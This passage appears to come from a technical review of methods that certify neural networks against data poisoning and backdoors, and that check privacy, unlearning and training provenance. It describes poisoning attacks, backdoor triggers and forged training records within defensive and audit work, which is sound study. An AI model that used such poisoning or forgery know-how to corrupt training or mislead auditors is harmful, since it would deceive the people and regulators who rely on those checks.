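They first tested AGT on household electricity consumption, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and batches of 10,000 examples. They obtained useful bounds on its prediction error even when the attacker could slightly change every example. The bounds were looser for wider and deeper networks.

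Flipped labels are harder to handle than small changes to features, because a flip moves the label across its whole range, while a feature moves by only ε. For a classifier with 128 hidden units, five flipped labels per batch widened the bounds about as much as small feature changes to 200 examples.

For larger networks, they assumed that most of the training had used clean data. One experiment used OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans, and a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units. They first trained the network to tell normal from abnormal scans, leaving the rarest type of abnormality out of the training data. They then fine-tuned only the dense part on batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch showed the rare type, and the attacker could alter only those scans.

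The network's accuracy before fine-tuning is a natural baseline, because the bank could always decline to use the new data. The certified accuracy fell to that baseline with 600 flipped labels per batch, or a fifth of the new scans. Changing the features of about 500 scans by more than 0.02 had a similar effect.

AGT can also certify resistance to backdoors if the final proof covers changes to the test input as well as to the training data. On the retinal scans, certified accuracy fell below 50% once the attacker could change test inputs by 0.009, even with no poisoning. The finished network's lack of local robustness therefore limited this certificate more than the training did.

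The largest network was PilotNet, which predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. It has four sizes of convolutional layer and dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. Sosnin and colleagues again trained only the dense layers under the bounds, using a video with difficult lighting. Fine-tuning improved the predictions, but the certified error rose with the number of labels the attacker could change, and rose much faster if the attacker could change each label by more.

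### FullCert

FullCert also keeps an interval for every weight, but it assumes a different attacker, who can change every feature of every training example by up to ε but does not change the labels. The attacker can also change the test input by a small amount, so a certificate covers poisoning and adversarial examples together.

Lorenz and colleagues tested it on Two-Moons, an artificial data set in which two classes of points form interlocking half circles. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 points. The average certified accuracy over ten runs was 83.9% for ε = 0.0001, 71.5% for ε = 0.01 and 36.7% for ε = 0.1. For the larger values of ε, some runs diverged, depending on the initial weights.

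Batch size made almost no difference, unlike with AGT. This makes sense because the attacker can alter every example, so a larger batch also contains more altered examples. Larger networks helped only up to a point. With ε = 0.01, certified accuracy rose from 71.5% for 10 hidden units per layer to 79.0% for 30, then fell to 63.0% for 40.

They also trained a three-layer network to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, using 9,831 MNIST images and ε = 0.0001. Without pretraining on clean data, the certified accuracy was about 60%, while guessing would get half of the images right. The certificate also assumes a very weak attacker. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Changing a pixel in such an image shifts it by at least one full grey level, so the certificate doesn't cover any change an attacker could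 make to the file.

Pretraining on 100 clean examples improved the certified accuracy, but certified training added less when the pretrained network was already closer to its best possible accuracy.

FullCert took 7.6 seconds for 100 passes through Two-Moons, compared with 0.5 seconds for ordinary training. On the digits, each pass took 2 seconds instead of 0.38. Most of this overhead comes from software that is less optimised than standard libraries. The software also does not account for rounding errors.

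### Exact steps with relaxed weights

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids the main error in the worked example. It translates a complete training step, including the forward pass, loss, backward pass and update, into constraints for a general-purpose solver. Each ReLU needs a variable that is 0 or 1, as in ordinary verification, but a product such as weight times input now multiplies two unknowns, which makes the problem bilinear and harder to solve.

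For every weight, the solver finds the smallest and largest value it could have after the step. A network with m weights therefore requires solving 2m optimisation problems per step. MIBP-Cert then keeps only these ranges and starts the next step from them.

In the two-point example, this gives the exact range after two steps because the solver uses the same value of w in both places. The intervals can also shrink, for instance when a step uses clean data.

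But discarding the link between steps can make the bounds much wider. With a step size of 0.6 instead of 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.3S, which lies in [1.05, 1.95], and the second gives −0.5w + 0.3S = 0.15S, which lies in [0.525, 0.975]. High labels make the first step overshoot, and the second step corrects this. MIBP-Cert would allow high labels in the first step and low labels in the second, so it would give [0.075, 1.425], three times as wide.

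Lorenz and colleagues compared certified accuracy on Two-Moons:

| ε | AGT | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

Intervals are just as good for tiny changes, but at ε = 0.01 the exact steps gain about ten percentage points. The results for other small data sets are similar. With two-layer networks, MIBP-Cert certified 94% of breast cancer diagnoses at ε = 0.001 and 51% at ε = 0.01, compared with 83% and 38% for FullCert. For two species of iris at ε = 0.1, MIBP-Cert certified 100%, compared with 88% for FullCert.

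Lorenz and colleagues also argue that MIBP-Cert is more stable, because its standard deviation between runs at ε = 0.01 is 0.06, compared with 11.2 for FullCert. These numbers probably have different units. A deviation of 0.06 percentage points would be smaller than the effect of a single test example, unless the test set had more than 1,600 examples. The same table gives 0.10 for AGT, even though its intervals closely resemble FullCert's. If 0.06 means six percentage points, MIBP-Cert is still more stable, but by a factor of about two.

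The constraints can describe more than small changes to numbers. In a survey of 714 Americans over 50, some people had declined to answer questions about their mental health. Lorenz and colleagues let each missing answer take any valid value and asked whether this could change the trained network's predictions:

| Assumption about the training data | Predictions certified stable | Certified accuracy |
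|---|---|---|
| All answers are accurate | 100% | 56.3% |
| Missing mental health answers could be anything | 98.6% | 56.3% |
| All missing answers could be anything | 95.8% | 53.5% |
| People may have overstated their mental health by one level | 91.5% | 50.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 71 people, so the missing mental health answers could have affected the prediction for only one of them, and overstated mental health could have affected six. No attacker is involved, and an analyst could use the same calculation to decide whether a gap in the data matters. However, the network is right only 56.3% of the time.

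The amount of computation depends heavily on the batch size and ε. In the first two training steps, the solver explored 4 branches for batches of 10 examples and ε = 0.01, but 174,552 for batches of 100 and ε = 0.1.

### The whole training run as one problem

A solver can keep the link between steps if a single problem contains all of them. Sosnin and colleagues measured how much this helps on 128 points from a version of Two-Moons. They trained a classifier with 10 weights for 14 steps and let the attacker flip one label. The table shows the total width of the ten ranges, with the running time in brackets:

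| Method | One step at a time | Five steps at a time | All 14 steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 (2 s) | – | – |
| Linear relaxation | 311.3 (66 s) | 243.7 (86 s) | 207.7 (157 s) |
| Exact constraints | 198.5 (290 s) | 52.2 (15 h) | 15.3 (54 min) |

The linear relaxation replaces products with linear bounds and lets binary variables take values between 0 and 1. MIBP-Cert's strategy corresponds to applying the exact constraints one step at a time, which removes less than half of the width that intervals leave. Applying the exact constraints to all the steps together removes more than 95%. The linear relaxation still leaves a width of 207.7 when it covers all 14 steps, so linking the steps isn't enough by itself.

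With exact constraints, solving all 14 steps together was also faster than solving five at a time, probably because the whole run starts from known weights, while each later group of steps starts from a wide range of possible weights.

Retraining the classifier on all 128 data sets with one flipped label confirmed that the last result is exact. Retraining is also the simpler method for such a small attack, but it becomes impractical as the number of flips grows, since there are about 265 million ways to flip five of the 128 labels.

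Even exact ranges for the individual weights can leave some predictions unproven, because the final proof has to allow all combinations of weights within those ranges, including many that no data set produces. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, therefore add the test predictions to the same problem. The solver handles the altered data, the whole training run and the number of test errors together, which makes the method sound and complete.

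As it runs, the solver tracks the damage from the worst attack it has found so far and a proved upper limit on the damage from any attack. Anyone can check the first number by retraining on the altered data set. When the two numbers are equal, the solver has proved that the attack it found is optimal. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

Sosnin and colleagues tested this on models with a single linear layer, with a time limit of one hour per problem:

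- On Iris, with 80 training examples, the attacker could replace eight of them with arbitrary ones. Tighter constraints and a search that retrains the model on promising attacks greatly reduced the time needed for an exact answer.
- On records of 320 diabetes patients, the attacker could change 50 labels by up to 0.5. The optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling down.
- On 100 points from a version of Two-Moons, the attacker could flip labels. The solver proved the exact worst case for up to five flips. For six or more, it ran out of time and returned only a limit.

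The last result is only slightly better than brute force. The researchers' brute-force search, which retrained on every possible choice of flips, could settle cases with up to about four flips. There are 3.9 million choices for exactly four. But brute force can't handle arbitrary replacements or small changes to continuous features, because there are infinitely many of them.

The older bounding methods certified no test predictions in any of these experiments. They do better with large data sets, where each altered example has less influence. The exact method becomes harder to use as the data set grows, because each example adds variables to every step that uses it.

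### Voting among models trained on separate data

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a different method, Deep Partition Aggregation, in 2020. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. An altered example can affect only the model trained on it.

Suppose the bank trains 50 models, and they vote 35 to 15 to reject an application. Nine altered examples can change at most nine votes, which leaves a majority of 26 to 24. Ten could produce a tie. The certificate therefore covers up to nine altered examples, however drastically the attacker changes them.

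This assumes that an altered example stays in the same part of the data, for instance because the bank assigns records by a permanent customer number. Levine and Feizi assign examples with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number. If the hash depends on something the attacker can change, altering an example can move it to another part and affect two models. The same vote then guarantees the prediction against only four altered examples.

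The proof doesn't depend on how the models work or how long they train, so no bounds widen from step to step. It only requires that training each model on the same data always produces the same weights, which again requires fixed initial weights and a fixed data order.

The disadvantage is that each model is trained on very little data. Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with a published result for Deep Partition Aggregation on MNIST, where the attacker could flip labels. Deep Partition Aggregation used 3,000 models, or about 20 labelled images per model if the 60,000 training images are split evenly. Training them took about 20 hours, and they took up 3,000 times as much memory as a single model. AGT computed its bounds in a few seconds, after reducing each image to 32 numbers.

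The voting method still had a higher certified accuracy than AGT for every number of flipped labels. This comparison isn't exact, because the models in the vote were larger than AGT's and trained with fewer restrictions. AGT beat a third method only when the attacker could flip few labels. That method adds random noise to the labels and works only for linear models.

The voting certificate covers only the majority vote, so the bank has to run every model on each application instead of deploying a single network. Because all the models receive the same test input, the vote count alone doesn't protect against a backdoor trigger in that input.

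BagFlip, a related method from 2022, does cover changes to the test input. It trains 1,000 models on random samples of the data, and its guarantee holds with high probability. It assumes an attacker who can change a few features or labels completely, while FullCert assumes one who can make tiny changes to all features. When Lorenz and colleagues compared the two, each method did well against the attacker it was designed for and badly against the other.

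Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining voting with AGT. For the bank's 50 models, AGT might prove that some would vote the same way whatever the attacker did to a few of their training examples. The certificate could then cover more than nine altered examples. But AGT needs large batches to produce useful bounds, and each model trains on only a fiftieth of the examples.

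## Whether a single training record affects the answers

Bounds on altered training data are also useful when there is no attacker. A former customer may worry that the bank's network reveals her old loan default, or she may ask the bank to delete her record and want to know that it did. Both concerns involve comparing the network the bank trained on D with the one it would have trained without her record. If the two networks give the same answer to everything an outsider asks, the outsider can't tell from the answers whether her record was in the data.

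### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, uses random noise to make the two cases hard to tell apart. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for all data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

D and D′ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. With ε = 0, the record makes no difference to the probabilities. With ε = 1, it can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the customer's record was in the data. After seeing the result, they can be at most 73% sure it was with ε = 1, or 52.5% sure with ε = 0.1. A looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows a small probability of failure.

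The probabilities come from A's random choices, so differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not of one set of weights. A private procedure and an ordinary one could happen to produce the same weights. A deterministic procedure can satisfy the formula only by ignoring the data. It produces some result on D with probability 1, so to satisfy the formula it must produce the same result on every neighbouring data set, then on their neighbours, and so on.

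DP-SGD, the standard private training method, adds noise to the gradients. The noise has to be large enough to hide any record in any possible data set, even one unlike the bank's, and that much noise reduces accuracy.

Individual differential privacy, which Jordi Soria-Comas and colleagues proposed in 2017, protects only the records in one given data set. D is now the actual data, and only its neighbour D′ varies:

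e^(−ε) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

As *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases via Individual Differential Privacy* (2023) explains, D and D′ aren't interchangeable here, so the formula has to state both limits. But the noise can depend on the local sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result for this particular D. Ordinary differential privacy usually relies on the global sensitivity, the largest such change for any data set. For a yes-or-no decision, the global sensitivity is 1 because one record can change the decision in some data set, but the local sensitivity is 0 if no single record can change it in D.

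### Local differential classification privacy

Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, propose a property that needs no noise. It extends local robustness from one network to a whole family of them. Take a region I(x) around an input x and a label y. The property holds if every network in the family

A(D), and A(D without r) for every record r in D,

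gives the label y to every input in I(x). Training uses the same random seed each time, so the networks differ only because of the missing record.

The region can be the single input x, which is enough when an attacker sees only the label for that input. It can also be a small box around x, or all inputs that differ from x in one sensitive feature, such as sex. The property covers only the labels of inputs in the region, so a bank that also publishes its scores may still leak information.

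The direct check trains and verifies one more network than there are records. For the Adult data set, that means 32,562 networks. Reshef and colleagues' tool, Sphynx, trains only some of them and predicts the rest:

1. Train the network on all the data, then train 400 more, each without one randomly chosen record.
2. For each weight, collect the values from all these networks. Rescale and transform them so that they fit a known type of distribution.
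3. Use that distribution to predict an interval that should also contain the weight's value in a network Sphynx hasn't trained.
4. Train another 400 networks and repeat, until at least 90% of the intervals have almost stopped changing.
5. Verify that every network with weights inside the intervals gives the label y throughout the region.

Step 5 extends the translation into a mixed-integer program. Multiplying an unknown weight by an unknown value would normally make the constraints quadratic. But if the value v is never negative and the weight lies between l and u, the product lies between lv and uv, which are both linear in v. The values here are never negative because ReLU outputs cannot be negative and Reshef and colleagues scale the inputs to lie between 0 and 1.

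The intervals also include networks that no data set produces. Suppose one network computes x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 and another computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 3. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, both scores are 1. But the intervals allow both weights to be 1, which gives a score of −1, so Sphynx can't prove that the score is positive.

The experiments used nine networks with 100 to 200 hidden neurons, trained on Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and Taiwanese credit card records. Reshef and colleagues also ran the direct check in full, and Sphynx gave the same result in 93.3% of cases. In 5.5%, Sphynx failed to prove a property that was true, and in 1.1% it reported a false property as proved.

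It trained between 4% and 13% of the networks, which made training 13.6 times faster on average. Verification was about 17,000 times faster. For the smallest Adult network, training took 3.3 hours instead of 45 on one graphics processor, and checking one region took 0.35 seconds instead of 2.7 hours. Training for 45 hours is practical for a bank, so the main advantage is in checking many regions. If the region is a single input, the bank can run that input through all the networks and doesn't need a verifier.

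Sphynx's guarantee is weaker than the property it checks. With the settings in the experiments, the intervals contain any one unseen network with a probability of at least 90%, provided the fitted distributions are right, but they don't have to contain all of the networks at once. For the smallest Adult network, they contained 94.6% of the networks, so the proof didn't cover the effect of leaving out about 1,800 people's records. False proofs were rare because the networks outside the intervals usually give the same label. But the records the proof didn't cover are probably the unusual ones, because leaving those out changes the weights the most, and people with unusual records may have the most reason to worry about privacy.

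The fitted distributions also have to be accurate far beyond the observed values. A network with two layers of 100 neurons has more than 10,000 weights. To cover all of them with 90% probability, Sphynx uses intervals that each weight has a less than 1 in 100,000 chance of falling outside, but it fits each distribution to only about 2,000 values. The fit improves coverage from 55% to 84% of the networks, when the intervals simply run from the smallest to the largest observed value, to between 90% and 96%.

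### Adding noise only where a label could leak

A bank can't verify a region around an application it hasn't received yet. In *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) instead look for all the inputs whose label depends on a single record. Their tool, LUCID, is for services that return only a label. It trains the network N on all the records and another network for each record left out, without using Sphynx's shortcut.

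An input leaks if at least one of these networks disagrees with N about it. Leaking inputs lie near N's decision boundary, because removing one record moves the boundary only slightly. For each class c, LUCID computes a threshold β_c, the highest confidence with which N assigns c to a leaking input. Confidence here means the gap between the two highest scores. LUCID then answers queries as follows:

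- If N's confidence is above β_c, return N's label unchanged. Every network in the family agrees on it.
- Otherwise, pick a label at random, with N's label e^(ε/2) times as likely as any other. If the same input comes again, repeat the stored answer.

With two classes, the random choice returns N's label 50% of the time for ε = 0 and 62% for ε = 1. This is more noise than the formula requires. N's label could be e^ε times as likely as the other, which would give 73% for ε = 1.

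Computing β_c means searching all possible inputs and comparing N with thousands of other networks. Solving a separate problem for each network covered less than 5% of them in eight hours. LUCID therefore groups the networks and represents each group by intervals for the weights, as Sphynx does, but LUCID's intervals are guaranteed to contain every network in the group. Because N is nearly identical to the networks in each group, LUCID also bounds how much each neuron's value can differ between N and those networks.

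Branch and bound then splits groups into clusters of similar networks. In a small example, a group of four networks gives a threshold of 0.55. Splitting off the fourth network gives 0.52 for that network and 0.21 for the other three. The answer is the higher value, 0.52, so LUCID doesn't need to examine the other three individually. If time runs out, the highest remaining bound is safe to use, though using it adds noise to more inputs than necessary.

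Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested LUCID on 11 networks with up to 200 hidden neurons in the fully connected ones. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Method | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Running every query through all the networks | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Noise on every answer | 38.1 | 36.1 | 28.7 |
| DP-SGD | 42.3 (ε = 0.02) | 14.2 | 14.3 |
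| ALIBI, another private training method | 28.6 (ε = 0.02) | 19.3 | 2.7 |

Private training can't reach ε = 0, so those two methods used ε = 0.02 instead. LUCID took 4.8 hours on average to compute its thresholds. It then answered a query in 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds to run a query through all the networks.

The table makes the comparison with private training look more one-sided than it is. DP-SGD and ALIBI protect every possible data set, while LUCID protects only the one used here. DP-SGD also adds less noise at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.2, but did no better. Its accuracy on Adult was about 76% at both settings, which a network could match by predicting a low income for everyone. These results may be due more to poorly chosen training settings than to differential privacy.

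A bank that used LUCID this way would decide its borderline applications at random, and the average loss of 1.4 points doesn't show how many people that would affect. At ε = 0, random answers are right half the time, so they can lower accuracy by at most half their share. The worst network's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 94.7%, so at least 10% of its answers were random.

A more basic problem with the privacy guarantee is that the thresholds also depend on the training data. Suppose the model is the mean w of the training records and answers "yes" to a number x if w is greater than x. For the data {1, 2, 6}, w is 3, and without the 6 it is 1.5. The query x = 2.5 gets "yes" from the full model and "no" from the reduced one, so this query leaks, and LUCID answers it with a coin flip at ε = 0.

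Suppose the 6 were not in the data. For {1, 2}, w is 1.5, and leaving out one record makes it 1 or 2. All three models answer "no" to x = 2.5, so LUCID adds no noise and always returns "no". An outsider who knows about the 1 and the 2 and gets the answer "yes" can therefore be certain that the 6 was in the data.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe ε = 0 as a "perfect" guarantee for individuals. The formula for individual differential privacy allows this design if the set of noisy inputs that LUCID computed from D stays the same when D′ replaces D. But a bank that had never held the record would have computed a different set.

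### Noise that changes gradually

In 2007, Kobbi Nissim and colleagues proposed smooth sensitivity, which avoids this problem by limiting how quickly the amount of noise can change from one data set to the next. If you would have to replace many records before a single further change could affect the result, a little noise is enough.

Sosnin and colleagues bound smooth sensitivity with Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), the method from the previous section that keeps an interval for every weight during training. If AGT proves that a yes-or-no prediction stays the same whichever k records someone replaces, the smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βk), where β can be as large as ε/6. The bank codes the prediction as 0 or 1, adds noise from a Cauchy distribution with scale 6e^(−βk)/ε, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds 0.5. This makes every answer ε-differentially private in the full sense.

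For ε = 2 and β = 1/3, the effect of k is large:

- With k = 15, the scale is about 0.02, and the noise leaves the answer unchanged 98.7% of the time.
- With k = 0, where AGT can't prove anything, the scale is 3, and the answer stays the same only 55% of the time.
- Standard noise based on the global sensitivity leaves 82% of answers unchanged, whatever k is.

The method therefore helps with clear cases and makes borderline ones worse.

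Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on artificial clusters of points, retinal scans and film reviews. Accuracy stayed close to that of the model without noise at values of ε up to ten times smaller than with noise based on the global sensitivity. The benefit was greatest when the classes were well separated or the data set was large. But they compared the method only with noise based on the global sensitivity, and they note that adding noise to predictions has generally reduced accuracy more than private training has. The privacy loss also adds up over queries. By the simplest accounting, a thousand answers at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 100, whereas a privately trained network can answer any number of queries with no further privacy loss.

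Not every upper bound on smooth sensitivity can set the noise level, contrary to what they say, because a bound that is tight for D and loose for D′ would make the noise jump between them, as in LUCID. The plain interval version of AGT seems to avoid this. With k replacements, D can produce anything that a neighbouring data set can produce with k − 1, and the intervals appear to preserve this relationship at every training step. The bank would also have to compute the intervals for every k up to its maximum, because skipping values would bring back the jumps.

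### Deleting a record

Privacy law in the EU and elsewhere gives people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a row from a database is easy, but a network trained on that row may still reflect it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the row's influence from the network's weights.

Unlearning is exact if the updated network has the same distribution as one trained from scratch without the record. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) writes this as an equality between two probability distributions over models. If training involves no randomness, the two networks must have identical weights. Retraining from scratch achieves this but takes a lot of computation. SISA, a method from 2021, reduces the computation by splitting the data among several models, like the voting method in the previous section. The bank then has to retrain only the model that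 used the deleted record.

Approximate unlearning requires the two distributions to be close. Let U be the procedure that updates the weights after a request to delete record r. For every set S of possible weights,

Pr[U(A(D), D, r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without r) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality must hold with the two probabilities swapped. This is almost the formula for differential privacy. If A is already differentially private, the bank can satisfy it by leaving the weights alone, because the record never had much influence on them.

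*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) requires an unlearning algorithm to come with a certificate, and describes experimental results as insufficient where privacy is at stake. Many certificates estimate a record's influence from the slope of the loss function. Sosnin and colleagues point out that these estimates can be inaccurate for neural networks, and that two networks with similar weights may make different predictions.

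If AGT certifies that a decision is stable under the removal of up to k records, retraining without those records couldn't have changed the decision. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a bank could keep using its network while deletion requests come in, as long as every answer has a certificate and there have been fewer than k requests.

This is neither exact nor approximate unlearning, because the weights don't change. Someone who obtains the weights might still extract the record from them. The evidence is also limited. Sosnin and colleagues illustrate the idea with logistic regression on 3,000 artificial two-dimensional points. The area without certificates was smaller for removed records than for changed features, flipped labels or replaced records, because the bounds for removal only have to cover gradients of examples that are in the data. Sosnin and colleagues report no deletion experiment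 on a neural network, and they don't say how often every answer would have a certificate.

### Whether anyone can check a deletion

A customer who asks for a record to be deleted can see at most the network before and after the deletion. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that comparing the two can't show whether the company unlearned the record. Different data sets can produce the same model, as this report's one-weight example showed, so a company could "unlearn" a record without changing its model. For this reason, they call the definition behind approximate unlearning incorrect. In their view, the only claim a company can offer for audit is that it used a particular algorithm designed to allow outside scrutiny.

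Their conclusion is stronger than their objection to the definition. Suppose the model is again the mean of the data. If the bank deletes the 2 from {1, 2, 3}, the mean stays at 2, so leaving the model alone is correct and the deleted record has no remaining influence on it. If the bank deletes the 3 from {1, 3}, the mean should fall from 2 to 1. A bank that keeps w = 2 could claim that it had trained on {2, 2}, but an auditor who knows that the remaining data is {1} can retrain and refute this. So the definition gives a clear answer once the remaining data and the training procedure are fixed. An auditor who sees only the weights knows neither, so evidence about the procedure is necessary.

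*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* tries to avoid this requirement. It likewise calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" and replaces them with marginal unlearning, a condition of statistical independence that an auditor can test on a model's outputs. It proves that a model that meets this condition and remains accurate enough satisfies approximate unlearning.

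This would be an improvement for an auditor who can't retrain the network, but it addresses a different question from Thudi and colleagues'. A test of outputs can show that a model's answers carry little information about the deleted data, and a company might pass it without having run any deletion procedure. The test is also hard to apply to a single customer's data. The definitions compare distributions over many possible models, while the auditor of a finished network has only one model, drawn from one of those distributions. To estimate the effect of one record, the auditor would normally have to run the procedure many times, with and without that record.

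Researchers already audit differentially private training in this way. Suppose an attack classifies a record as present for 60% of the networks trained with it and 20% of those trained without it. If δ is zero, the formula implies that ε is at least ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1, apart from sampling error. This can refute a company's claim that ε is 0.5. It can't confirm a claim that ε is 2, because a better attack might succeed more often. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites several of these audits, and its title also refers to auditing the algorithm rather than the finished model. It also cites *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024).

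If AGT certifies that a decision would stay the same without the customer's record, it doesn't matter for that decision whether the bank retrained its model. But the proof covers only the data the bank gave AGT, and a customer who doesn't trust the bank to delete her record has little reason to trust it about which data it used.

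## Proving which data produced a set of weights

An auditor who won't take the bank's word needs proof that these weights result from running this code on this dataset. Regulators, rights holders and states want similar proofs. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for general-purpose models at about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training, but regulators depend on developers' reports about their own runs, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that people with copyrighted or private data want assurance that nobody trained on it without their consent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements between states can depend on whether each side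 can check the other's compliance.

Since different datasets can produce the same weights, the evidence has to come from the training run.

The auditor could train the network again from the bank's data, code and random seed. But *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The weights also wouldn't match exactly, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0. Machine learning software picks whichever order runs fastest at the time, so the weights from two runs of the same recipe gradually diverge.

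### Recomputing parts of the run

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check that takes less computation in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint, and records which examples each step used. The verifier later picks some segments of the run, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one and repeats the steps. A segment passes if the resulting weights are within a tolerance δ of the checkpoint recorded at its end.

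Replaying a few segments can be enough to catch a false one. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share s of the segments is false and the verifier replays k at random, the chance of catching a false one is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. For a 95% chance, 29 replays are enough if 10% of the segments are false, and 299 if 1% are.

This works only if the trainer can't adjust the record after learning which segments the verifier will check. Nguyen and colleagues therefore require the trainer to publish a Merkle root of each epoch's checkpoints (an epoch is one pass through the data). The trainer hashes every checkpoint, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any checkpoint would change the root. The trainer can later prove that a checkpoint belongs to a collection of a million by revealing about 20 hashes.

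*SciCheck* tests this on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. It also compares statistics of the gradients with those from a network that the verifier has trained. The statistics revealed heavy tampering with every gradient. But a fabricated run that copied its statistics from genuine training looked as normal as a genuine one, and only the replay detected it. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mostly because of the verifier's own network, so it saves computation only if the verifier can reuse that network for several submissions. The replay took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

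### Forged records

Allowing for rounding gives a dishonest trainer some room, because many different checkpoints can lie within the tolerance, as Thudi and colleagues point out. Sometimes a false record can even reproduce the weights exactly. Suppose the model is y = wx, the loss is half the squared error, w is 0 and the step size is 0.1. The gradient, (wx − y)x, is then −xy, so the examples (1, 2) and (2, 1) both move w to 0.2. A trainer who used one can record the other, and the replay will match.

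Researchers have produced false training records for neural networks too. Some pass the original check and take less computation than honest training, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Others are made by data forging, which keeps the genuine checkpoints but names different training examples. A company could use a forged record to deny that it had trained on someone's data, or to claim, without retraining, that it had deleted that data.

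In a real network, the substitute examples have to reproduce the change in every weight, and existing forging methods do this only approximately. Suliman and colleagues measured how much honest replays differ from each other for fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. The errors from forged data were often several orders of magnitude larger than these differences, so a verifier who sets the tolerance at the size of the differences would detect them.

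The choice of tolerance is therefore crucial. *Proof-of-Learning* suggests the average size of a few gradient updates as a rule of thumb. This is far too generous for a verifier who replays a single step, because skipping the step would leave an error of about that size. In a later paper than their work on counting violations, Baluta and colleagues accept no error at all. They prove that existing methods can't forge data exactly. Suliman and colleagues object that honest trainers would often fail this test too, because the verifier may not have the original hardware and software.

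Better forgeries may still appear. Thudi and colleagues proved that forging becomes almost certain to succeed as batches grow, if the trainer can draw unlimited examples from the underlying distribution, which real trainers can't do. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, though nobody has proved, that finding an exact substitute is computationally infeasible even for logistic regression when the substitute must be a valid image with whole-number pixel values and a proper label.

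### Fixing the data and the seed in advance

The substitution in the example depends on knowing that w is 0. At w = 0.2, the gradients for (1, 2) and (2, 1) are −1.8 and −1.2, so the substitution no longer works. Choi and colleagues use this in their Proof-of-Training-Data protocol, which makes the trainer choose the dataset before it can know the weights.

The trainer hashes every example, joins these hashes and a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get the random seed. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated seed, so the trainer can steer the run through the initial weights or data order only by trying one seed after another.

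A trainer could still invent checkpoints and hope that the verifier replays other ones. To catch this without retraining, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a language model fits a text unusually well just after training on it and then partly forgets it. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they compute

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so M is high if the model predicts d better than texts it wasn't trained on. In an accurate record, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the segment that contains d.

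The jumps also give an upper bound on how much of a segment the trainer skipped. Skipped texts should have the same distribution of jumps as held-out texts. So if 10% of held-out texts have jumps below some value, but only 3% of the segment's texts do, the trainer can have skipped at most about 30% of the segment's texts.

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also confirmed the memorisation effect on public checkpoints of the Pythia models, with up to a billion parameters. Using 1% of the data, the test detected checkpoints that they had interpolated between two real ones. It could also detect segments in which the trainer had skipped 5% of the data. These tests took 1.3% as much computation as the training run, but replaying one of the 18 segments adds another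 5.6%.

Undeclared data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test texts it doesn't know about. The researchers added extra data to a single segment, either 50% more web text or 5% computer code, and the memorisation test didn't detect it. But the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and a replay confirmed the addition. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected. Choi and colleagues therefore say that the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

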